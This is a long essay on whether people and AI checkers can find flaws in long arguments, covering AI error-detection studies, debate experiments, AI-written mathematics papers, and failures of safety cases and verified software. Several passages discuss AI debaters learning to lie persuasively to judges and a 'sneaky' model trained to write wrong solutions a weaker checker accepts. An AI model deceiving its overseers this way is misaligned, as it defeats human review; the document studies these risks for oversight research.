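For at least a third of the flawed solutions, o3-mini gave the right verdict without finding the right error. The model also rejected nearly half of the correct solutions (last column), which helps to explain this result. It often rejected solutions without a good reason, and when the solution was flawed, that verdict happened to be right. A checker that rejected every solution would score 100 percent in the first column.

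False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, where half the solutions were flawed. If only one solution in a hundred were flawed, about 98 percent of o3-mini's rejections would be false alarms, but a solution it accepted would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. These estimates hold only if real flaws are as easy to detect as the ones in the test.

The figures for naming the error are somewhat too low. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to decide whether an explanation matched the experts' explanation, and people can reasonably disagree about which step of a bad argument is the first wrong one. When the researchers gave a model the correct and flawed solutions side by side, its description of the first error matched the experts' only 74 percent of the time. The best models' 62 and 65 percent should be compared with that figure. All five models date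 from early 2025 or before, and current models are far more capable, so the percentages are weak evidence of what AI can do now. When testing newer models, it still matters whether they give the right reason as well as the right verdict.

Another test more closely resembles a safety case with a true conclusion but a bad argument. GPT-4 had written explanations of why certain programs were correct or incorrect, and human programmers found problems in half of the explanations that reached the right verdict (323 of 648). Recchia and colleagues then selected flawed explanations with the right verdict and asked models to identify what was wrong. The best model matched the experts' criticism 24 percent of the time, and a human programmer did so 26 percent of the time. The task was hard partly because experts disagreed about what was wrong. But models and people also frequently missed subtle errors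 when the conclusion was right, perhaps because the conclusion gave them no reason to look.

This is a serious weakness for safety reviews. A model may be safe today for reasons its developer misunderstands, and the developer may then reuse the same argument for the next model, where the conclusion is false. A reviewer who asks only whether the first model seems safe has no reason to look for the error.

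### People against models, and the effect of a warning

Whether people or models found more errors depended on the subject. In the medical set, o3-mini named the error that experts had identified in 66 percent of flawed answers, and a single clinician did so in 34 percent. In Lojban, a human expert named 87 percent of the errors and every model did much worse. Recchia and colleagues had chosen medical questions that were difficult for GPT-4, which had answered 80 percent of them wrongly. The questions were also hard for the clinicians, who spent a median of 29 minutes on each with internet access and agreed with the official answer only a little more than half the time.

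The clinicians judged GPT-4's written answers, and only before the last 170 of the 319 questions were they told that the model got just 20 percent of such questions right. After this warning, the one clinician who worked through the whole set agreed with the model 58 percent of the time, down from 69 percent, and with the official answers 58 percent of the time, up from 46 percent. The other doctors, who shared the questions between them, did not change noticeably. The researchers had not designed this as an experiment, and the later questions may have been easier. Still, the first clinician accepted most of the model's answers even after the warning, so a fluent argument can evidently persuade a qualified reader who has half an hour and good reason to doubt it.

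Warnings may not help AI models much either, at least with their own work. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) reports that reasoning models often relied on premises that did not exist and left their proofs incomplete. Asking them to reflect on specific kinds of failure did not effectively fix these problems, so developers should not rely much on a model's review of a safety argument it wrote.

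### Judges with an AI assistant

A person and a model can also work together. The usual experiment gives a judge a task that is too hard for them alone but that experts can solve, so the researchers know the right answer. Recchia and colleagues review the main results from 2022 to 2024:

- Saunders and colleagues gave people AI-written criticisms of summaries, and they found about 50 percent more flaws than they did alone.
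- Bowman and colleagues let people question a language model before answering, and they did better than either the people or the model alone.
- Khan, Michael, Kenton and their colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI model or person argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Judges were generally more accurate with debate. In the studies by Khan and Kenton, they also became more accurate as the debaters became more capable.

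These results are encouraging for debate, since the human trials of 2020 had gone badly. But the experiments measured only whether the judge chose the right answer. Even the most varied of them, by Kenton and colleagues, used questions without expert notes on where a wrong argument fails, except for one set of artificial logic puzzles. So the researchers could not tell how often a judge sided with the honest debater because of a real flaw, and how often because of a false but convincing objection.

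Recchia and colleagues explain why this matters as questions get harder. If judges become less accurate, they may only be making more random mistakes, which would give debaters little reason to lie. But false arguments may instead have started to win more often, and further training would then teach debaters to use them. Only a record of the real flaws can show which has happened. Debaters may also do better with an answer they can explain than with one they believe. A model that predicts the next word of a text from thousands of faint patterns may be unable to defend its best guess to a judge, and may argue for a worse guess that has a simple justification.

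In several of these experiments, the debaters argued about questions on a short story and could quote from it, but the judge could not see the whole story. The judge could easily have read it if the researchers had not hidden it, and the debate itself was short enough to read in full. In a safety case with thousands of linked claims, the argument itself would be too long to read, and a quotation from one part would not show whether the other parts support it.

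### From eleven sentences to fifty thousand claims

The arguments in Recchia and colleagues' law, medicine and Lojban set average eleven sentences, short enough that experts could read them closely and mark each sentence. Researchers need texts this short because someone has to know where the errors are. If an argument were too long for anyone to find its flaws, researchers could plant an error in it, but they could not mark the errors it already contained.

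Planted flaws may also differ from the ones that matter. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a deceptive model, or one trained in debate, might make different errors from those in their sets. Kirchner and colleagues came closer to testing deceptive errors in 2024 by training a "sneaky" AI model to write wrong solutions that a weaker model would accept, and a "helpful" one to write correct solutions. The training made the explanations easier to check, with a modest loss of accuracy. But the problems were grade-school mathematics, in which a competent adult can find the flaw without help.

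A rough calculation shows how the results might apply to a long argument. Suppose a developer splits a safety case of 50,000 claims into 5,000 parts of ten claims each, and one part contains a flaw. If an AI checker performs on each part as o3-mini did on the science questions, it will probably reject the flawed part, but it will also reject about 2,200 sound ones, so people would have to review nearly half the safety case. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, they would have to review about 50 parts. A small team could manage that, especially if the checker names a specific error in each part. People can often confirm or dismiss a named error quickly, but they have to reread the whole part if the checker rejects it without giving a reason.

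Because a checker of this kind sees only one part at a time, even a better one would miss any flaw that appears only when parts are compared, such as the two readings of "software flaws" in the safety case for the office assistant.

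## Studies of AI-written proofs: whether checking can replace understanding

If an AI checker caught every flaw in a long argument, including conflicts between its parts, people could know that the argument holds without anyone knowing why. Computer scientists have disagreed since the 1970s about how valuable such knowledge is, and in late 2026 AI models began to produce large amounts of it.

### The social-process thesis

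In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an attack on attempts to prove computer programs correct. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, generalize it and use it in their own work, not just because someone has written a proof. The paper cited Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everybody ignored. They thought a proof that a program is correct would do even worse, because it is long and dull and concerns only that program. Nobody would read it, so it would never earn the kind of belief that a good theorem does.

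The philosopher James Fetzer rejected this reasoning in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who has read it, since a community can accept a bad proof or overlook a good one. But he was just as critical of program verification, because a proof can only be about an abstract program, while users depend on a physical machine. For example, a mathematician discovered in 1994 that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong, so even a program with a perfect proof could have given wrong answers on that chip.

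Defenders of verification mostly replied that they had never promised certainty about physical machines. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out that all applied mathematics has the same gap between a model and the physical thing. An engineer's calculation about a bridge is about a model of the bridge, and it is still worth doing. Other researchers extended their proofs to cover compilers and processor designs, which narrows the gap but can't close it.

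Fetzer's point is true no matter how good the checker is. The 1979 thesis is easier to test, because it implies that people will get little from proofs that nobody reads. For decades there were few such proofs, partly because they took so much work to write. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) recalls that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and programming. They wrote more than twenty lines of proof for every line of code. AI models have removed most of that work.

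### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased AI model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model spent an average of three hours on each result. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned readers of possible errors in results it had not formalized.

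OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen papers by 8 October. OpenAI said it had formalized 300 top-line results out of 719 papers, or about 42 percent.

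Kevin Buzzard mentions on Xena that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is very weak evidence for machine checking, because the three papers shared a single error. Since 58 percent of all the papers had no formal proof, the error would probably have been among those papers even if Lean made no difference.

### Three objections, and the replies

DeMillo and Lipton responded to the release in November 2026 (their coauthor Perlis died in 1990). In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that people can't keep up because writing a proof now takes almost no effort, while reading one takes as much as ever. They group their objections under specification, regress and utility.

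The objection about specification is that someone still has to check the definitions. In Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, the number of corners, minus the edges, plus the faces, equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler was thinking of solids without holes or hollows, and mathematicians needed about a century to find a definition that excluded the others. DeMillo and Lipton warn that an AI model can get a definition slightly wrong and then write a flawless proof of something irrelevant.

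Buzzard found this when he compared OpenAI's papers with their Lean code, and DeMillo continues to collect examples on his blog. Number 10's *SP-03* (2026) describes Left to Solve, a website where people can point their AI agents at any of 45,232 open problems. Press reports in December put the number solved at 2,616, but DeMillo writes that many of the accepted proofs address the wrong question.

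People who formalize mathematics with AI agree that humans need to read the definitions, but they consider the task manageable. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) points out that a reviewer can read them without mastering the techniques in the proof. *Prove2Me* (2026) describes a platform where people review the goal, its definitions and the main intermediate results, while AI agents fill in everything between them.

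Euler's formula is also an odd example to use against formal proof, because Lean would have required an author to define "solid" before starting. If that definition allowed picture frames, the formula would have no correct proof. DeMillo and Lipton go further, predicting that for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report FAILED", but Lean had already accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups.

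DeMillo and Lipton use "regress" to mean the question of who checks the checker. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a hidden flaw into a program whose source code looks clean. Anyone who relies on Lean also relies on its kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, and the operating system underneath. DeMillo and Lipton add that one false result in a shared library would let people prove anything, and that it might go unnoticed among millions of unread proofs. They call this a "Single Point of Collapse" and cite the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture as a warning.

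Two parts of this objection are mistaken. The first is that a reader must also trust the AI model that produced the proof, which a certificate is meant to make unnecessary. The second is that nanoda failed in the Collatz case because of blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel. Lean's developers traced the failure to a separate bug. The risk to shared libraries is real, but after developers fix a kernel, they can recheck everything that depends on it, whereas nobody can reread the printed mathematical literature each time someone finds a mistake.

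Formal checking also finds errors that readers have missed. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents, under the team's supervision, wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days to prove a theorem behind MIP\* = RE, a landmark result in quantum complexity theory. The team corrected side conditions and error bounds in the published proof and obtained a better error exponent in the main theorem. Thomas Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture wore out its referees, has an obvious reason to want such checks. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he writes that what matters to him in mathematics is its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

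The objection about utility is stronger, because it would remain even if every definition and kernel were perfect. DeMillo and Lipton say that an unreadable proof conveys a single bit, verified or not. A good proof gives its readers methods for other problems, and sometimes even a wrong one leads to new mathematics when people refute it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know they are true until he has studied them.

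Langley, writing about software, takes almost the opposite view, that if the statement being proved is right, only the existence of a proof matters. Langley allows for two practical problems, which are that large proofs can overwhelm the checker and that someone has to adapt them when the code changes. I think these views conflict less than they seem to.

A programmer wants a program that works, while a mathematician wants a proof that is correct and also gives ideas for the next theorem. Someone deciding whether to approve an AI model is closer to the programmer, at least when making that decision.

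Experts have started to read some of OpenAI's proofs. One settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns optimization problems that are hard to solve even approximately. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof closely with Subhash Khot (who proposed the conjecture), Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, other colleagues and the AI model GPT-6 Astra. She then gave two whiteboard talks on it and agreed to give a two-hour lecture in Austin.

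This is close to a test that DeMillo and Lipton propose, in which they challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the floor. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so a company could try this. Moshkovitz's talks show that an AI-written proof can enter the social process that the 1979 paper described. They also support the paper's point about attention, since several leading experts worked on just one of 372 results.

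### Compression debt

AI-written proofs may be hard to read because the theorems are hard or because the models write badly. A December 2026 paper measured one kind of bad writing, which it calls compression debt. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written summary, explains the term as the extent to which an author writes a proof out in full instead of splitting it into named lemmas that later work can use.

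Suppose a proof needs the same twenty-line calculation in five places. Writing it out each time takes a hundred lines. Proving it once as a lemma and citing it five times takes about twenty-five, and other people can cite the lemma too. Both versions are correct, but the hundred-line version has more compression debt.

The researchers used the 156,127 theorems in Mathlib, whose dependencies Lean records exactly. They also compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times longer and had far more compression debt. Both people and agents were less likely to build on a theorem with high debt. Among theorems of the same length, the ones agents chose to build on had about as much debt as the ones people chose, so agents seem to share human preferences when choosing theorems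 to use, but not when writing their own proofs.

The link between debt and reuse may not be entirely causal. A project's last theorem often has a long proof, and fewer people would build on it however well written it was. *Lean Census* (2026) also finds longer proofs and more single-use text in AI-written libraries, but cautions that the libraries' purpose and age may explain part of the difference. A team that wants to settle one problem has less reason to write reusable lemmas than Mathlib's maintainers do.

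Difficulty doesn't seem to explain all of it, though. *Studying proof data with proof theory* found that AI-written proofs achieve 31 percent of the shortening available from reusing intermediate results, compared with 73 percent for Mathlib's proofs. Among proofs that use no automatic search tools, the figures are 55 and 86 percent. Mathlib's proofs did better than the AI-written ones at every length from 30 steps up, so the gap doesn't seem to arise only because long proofs are harder to organize.

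Different kinds of revision remove very different amounts of this excess. *LeanPolish* (2026) describes a tool that makes small automatic edits and keeps only those that Lean accepts. The tool shortened two sets of AI-written proofs noticeably but barely shortened Mathlib's.

| Revision | Applied to | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review and maintenance over several years | Human-written proofs | A few percent |
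| Automatic small edits | Two sets of AI-written proofs | 6.1 and 19.7 percent |
| A complete rewrite within five days, with Claude's help | The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Over 99 percent |

If each round of maintenance shortened a proof by 5 percent, making it twenty times shorter would take 59 rounds. This comparison is a little unfair because maintainers started with human proofs, which had less to remove. Still, cutting a fifth from a proof that is twenty times too long leaves it sixteen times too long. Large reductions require someone to reorganize the argument, and *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) cites Terence Tao's observation that agents rarely find such reorganizations on their own. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests deliberately looking for them by searching for equivalent proofs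 that are shorter relative to a shared library.

Reviewers of a long AI-written safety argument should ask for a rewrite before they accept that it has no short version. This is fairly safe with a formal proof, because the kernel can check the new version against the same statement. Nobody has an equivalent check for prose, so an editor might shorten a safety case by dropping the one unfavorable test result. Rewriting may also still leave an argument very long. If the proof of the classification of finite simple groups became twenty times shorter, it would still have more than two million lines.

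### What STOC now asks of authors

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has changed its rules for 2027 in response to AI-written papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions after a talk. The 99-member program committee voted for these rules, which it calls experiments:

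- Each author may submit at most five papers.
- Authors must be human and give their names, and the conference posts every submission publicly.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but have to disclose it.
- Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the results, the main ideas and the difficulties.

The video rule concerns understanding, not correctness. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* forbid authors to use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

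STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules, and the public list shows 1,665. The video may also be easier to pass than the committee hopes, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI model wrote, and viewers can't ask the author questions. DeMillo and Lipton's test is better in this respect. A regulator could adopt it by asking a named person at an AI company to explain the company's safety argument and answer questions about it live.

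### Noticing when an assumption fails

Someone who understands the argument would be useful even if it were already known to be correct, especially after something has changed. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that the usefulness of mathematics can't be separated from understanding it, because people who don't understand it can't work out what they need to know.

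Suppose a company proves in Lean that its AI agent cannot send customer files to outsiders. The proof assumes that everything the agent sends passes through a filter. A year later, an engineer lets the agent use a printer in a partner's office. The proof is still valid and every kernel still accepts it, but it no longer describes the agent. Someone who knows that the argument depends on the filter will ask whether print jobs go through it, while knowing only that Lean accepted the proof gives no particular reason to ask.

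A formal proof can help, because the company can list the proof's explicit assumptions and review them after every change. But a definition may still leave something out. If the formal model defines "send" as making a web request, the assumption about the filter remains true, but the model omits the printer. No proof kernel checks for this gap between the abstract program and the machine, which Fetzer described.

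Teams can lose the knowledge they need to notice such things. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that Storey uses "cognitive debt" to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its own system. AI models may soon write a new proof whenever the old one stops applying, so the company might not need anyone to repair the old one by hand. It would still need someone to notice that the printer makes a new proof necessary.

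## Deployed systems: what accident inquiries and bug studies found

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the burning part of the fuselage, and all 14 people on board died. According to the Nimrod safety case, finished the year before, a hot-air pipe in that area was in use only while the engines started, but in fact it was routinely in use throughout the flight.

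### The Nimrod safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling. It could escape through a valve, run back along the outside of the fuselage, re-enter through joints and seals, and reach a bay containing the pipe, which could be as hot as 400 degrees.

The Ministry of Defence had required safety cases for its aircraft since September 2002. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case and a ministry team the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and deliberately did not disclose the scale of this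 at the handover meetings in 2004. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the pipe, was among those left both open and unclassified. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry team did not read them carefully and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

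The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* uses the Nimrod as a warning and lists false statements in its safety case:

| Claim in the safety case | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only during engine start | It also supplied extra air conditioning throughout the flight |
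| The pipes were insulated, so their surfaces stayed cooler than the air inside | Some parts had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

Someone who flew or maintained the aircraft could probably have corrected each row on sight, without following a long argument. But hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, knew the safety case existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. A proof assistant would not have helped, since it would have accepted the claim about the fire suppression system as a premise.

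The people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But its permanent mid-air refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and the RAF had been using the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s, so much of that record was weak evidence about the risk in 2006. There was also a direct warning in November 2004, when a hot-air pipe ruptured on another Nimrod, but Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that nobody considered what this meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

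### Length, readers and the trouble with short versions

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod case was typical of military safety cases. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, repeated the review's criticisms. Safety cases were too long and repetitive, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices and produce a document with a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The consultants who wrote them might never have seen the aircraft, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. Above all, the writers argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what could make it unsafe.

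He still considered safety cases invaluable and wanted the ministry to keep them, renamed "risk cases". He thought the ministry should write them itself, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and that each should be succinct and easy to understand. Lord Cullen had heard many of the same complaints in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, several years before XV230 was lost, so knowing about these faults was evidently not enough to prevent them.

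Haddon-Cave describes how the people who approved the Nimrod's safety case signed it off at a PowerPoint session. They saw a short version, so brevity alone would not have saved the aircraft. A short document can easily hide the one hazard that matters. Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, gives the example of a diagram that claims "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites a hazard log as evidence, when the log is much less reassuring. The Nimrod argument was not compact, even though the slides were short, because nobody could judge from them whether it held.

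An accident inquiry can show how a safety case failed, but inquiries happen only after accidents. We don't know how many equally careless safety cases were written for systems that never had an accident, or how many careful safety cases prevented one.

### Fallacies in three published safety cases

Examining safety cases without waiting for an accident is a better way to find out how common bad arguments are. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues collected eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that readers could follow without specialist knowledge. Two reviewers read each argument separately, then agreed on which of their objections were real fallacies. For the two European cases, the reviewers looked only at diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which shows claims and evidence as linked boxes.

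| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Fallacies after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Burying radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay in Switzerland | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 |

One claim in the first case was that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crew training design was valid. Of the four statements supporting it, three said only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The waste case was the best of the three. Its argument had to hold for ten million years. One weakness was that it gave no evidence for the claim that uncertainties had been treated pessimistically.

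There were somewhat fewer than 45 separate mistakes, because 15 of the 29 in the first case are repetitions of one bad inference. Some evidence that seemed missing from the diagrams may have been in the accompanying text. Both European cases were preliminary, and a fallacy in an argument doesn't make its conclusion false. Still, each of these short documents on serious subjects contained at least two gaps.

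The reviewers agreed on surprisingly few fallacies. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer A flagged ten and reviewer B flagged eight, but only four were the same. B found 40 percent of what A found. If B had found 40 percent of everything, there would be about 20 fallacies in those two pages, including six that neither reviewer noticed. The true number could be higher, since some fallacies are harder to spot than others and both reviewers would tend to miss those. Anyone who commissions two independent reviews of a safety case can make the same rough estimate if the reviewers write down their objections before they talk to each other.

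### Confirmation bias and the search for doubts

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the task itself is at fault. In a 2011 paper she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting research in which it was extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without this bias.

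Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous with or without them. Britain also began to require them offshore in response to an accident, the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

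Her charge of bias is harder to dismiss. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from the same bias "in spades". *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from the same list, adds that some companies present identical arguments for identical equipment under both systems of regulation, and that assessors seem to approach the two in the same way. These replies suggest that safety cases may be no more prone to bias than the alternatives, but they don't show that the bias is small. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject some of the published objections but accept this one as credible. They also point out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective or worth what they cost.

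One response is to make the search for doubts part of the method. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and eliminate them. They distinguish doubts about a claim, about its evidence, and about the step from one to the other. Applied to the Nimrod, the method might have gone like this:

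- Claim: the pipe cannot ignite fuel during flight.
- Evidence: according to the design documents, the pipe is in use only during engine start.
- Doubt about the claim: has anyone ever found the pipe hot in flight?
- Doubt about the evidence: do crews still operate the aircraft as the documents describe?
- Doubt about the step: could the pipe stay hot enough to ignite fuel after the engines have started?

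Any of these questions could have led someone to ask the crew. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, similarly requires the people who write a safety case to record and answer such doubts, called defeaters. This is sensible, but there is little evidence yet that it reduces bias in practice. A team that believes its system is safe may list only the doubts it already knows how to answer, so somebody outside the team should be able to add to the list. Kelly has complained that industries train people to write safety cases but often forget to train anyone to criticize them.

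### Modules, contracts and what falls between them

A large safety case usually has many authors, who need a way to rely on each other's work. Kelly extended GSN in 2001 to cover modular safety cases. Each module lists which of its claims other modules may use, and under what conditions. A contract between two modules records which claim in one supports which claim in the other. It also records that their conditions are compatible.

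Suppose the signalling module of a railway's safety case depends on every train stopping within 1,000 metres. The brake module contains the claim that trains stop within 800 metres from speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour on dry rails. The distances are compatible, but the signals also have to work in the rain, so the two teams cannot complete the contract until someone tests the brakes on wet rails. If the railway later buys new brakes, the signalling team doesn't have to redo its argument as long as the new brakes satisfy the same contract.

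The whole-airspace case shows what can go wrong without a contract between neighbouring regions. Part of its argument was that European airspace was safe because each region was safe, but this left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. Both reviewers caught the omission, one of the few things they agreed on. Handovers would have been difficult to leave out if someone had had to write such a contract.

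But a contract covers only the interactions somebody has thought of. On the Nimrod, the refuelling valve and the hot-air pipe belonged to different systems with no designed connection, but fuel reached the pipe by running along the outside of the aircraft. A fuel team and an air-conditioning team could have written flawless modules and an accurate contract without mentioning this route. Aircraft engineers therefore also do zonal analysis, in which they examine everything in one part of the aircraft, whatever system it belongs to. Modular review of any safety argument similarly needs a person or team assigned to look for effects that cross module boundaries.

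Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also asks in its guidance for safety cases to be intelligible and structured to suit the people who will use them, including operators and maintenance staff. Meeting this requirement would have dealt with the Nimrod's main problem. The regulator's specialists read a sample of a large safety case, concentrating on the parts that matter most for safety. Like mathematical referees who read only the difficult passages, they can miss an error in a part that looks routine.

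### Would formal logic help?

Some researchers have proposed writing safety arguments in formal logic so that a computer can check them. Patrick Graydon surveyed these proposals in *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* (2015) and found that their advocates gave little evidence for the benefits they claimed. Formalization may also restrict the audience to people who can read formal logic. RAF mechanics could have corrected the Nimrod safety case, but most of them could not have read it in that form.

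The fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues found support Graydon's doubts. A checker would reject an argument whose conclusion did not follow from its premises, but engineers could get it to pass by adding a premise such as "if someone has specified the training, its design is valid". The argument would be just as bad as before. Formalization does make this assumption explicit, so a reviewer might notice it. Graydon suggested experiments that could test whether reviewers notice more bad assumptions this way.

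AI models have since made formal arguments far easier to write. This weakens the objection that they take too much work, but doesn't help the mechanics.

### What the proofs about seL4 and CompCert cover

Formal methods have a much better record where the claim is about a program, because a program is already written in an exact language. The operating-system kernel seL4 keeps programs on the same machine from interfering with one another. The 2009 paper *seL4*, by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, describes a proof in the proof assistant Isabelle that about 8,700 lines of C code do only what an abstract specification allows. The proof rules out whole classes of errors in that code, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Earlier use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects, and trying to prove it correct revealed 144 more.

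The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the kernel and some 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, and to security properties such as preventing one program from reading another's data. These proofs still depend on the hardware behaving as its formal model describes. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many Intel processors read memory they were not supposed to access. Nothing was wrong with the proof, but the seL4 developers had to add a workaround for those processors.

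CompCert, a C compiler created by Xavier Leroy, comes with a proof that the program it produces behaves as the source code prescribes. The guarantee does not cover source code with mistakes for which C defines no behavior, such as dividing by zero. The proof also originally left out several stages of compilation, including the first steps of reading the source code and the final steps of turning assembly language into a file the machine can run.

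In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers, including CompCert. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. They found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. None of those 11 was in the stages that improve and translate the code. CompCert's developers had verified those stages, and every other compiler tested had errors in them. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer make the latest CompCert produce wrong code, despite about six years of computing time.

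One of the CompCert problems arose because the proof relied on an inaccurate model of the processor. For a program that needed a lot of memory, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432. The processor has only 16 bits for that number, enough for −32,768 to 32,767, but the formal model had no such limit, so the instruction was correct in the model and impossible on the real chip. The assembler, a separate, unverified program, rejected the instruction, so no user received a faulty program. In 2022 David Monniaux and Sylvain Boulmé reviewed everything CompCert's guarantee still depends on, and again found that possible weaknesses included the models of the source and target languages and the way the compiler calls unverified code.

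### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the broadest study of this kind. A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when a computer crashes or the network loses messages. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are notoriously easy to get wrong. The study examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved the core code correct. The researchers read the code, tested it, and simulated network and disk faults.

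| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and other resources (the "shim layer") | 11 | A server removed its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A test meant to check that a photo existed checked that its caption existed, which was already known |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, another tool reported that the program had passed |
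| Protocols | 0 | |

In a particularly worrying case, IronFleet's prover could not start on some machines because of incompatible files, and the tool that ran it then reported every program as verified, even one with an obviously false assertion. The prover's logic was fine, but the tool had stopped reading its output before reaching the error message.

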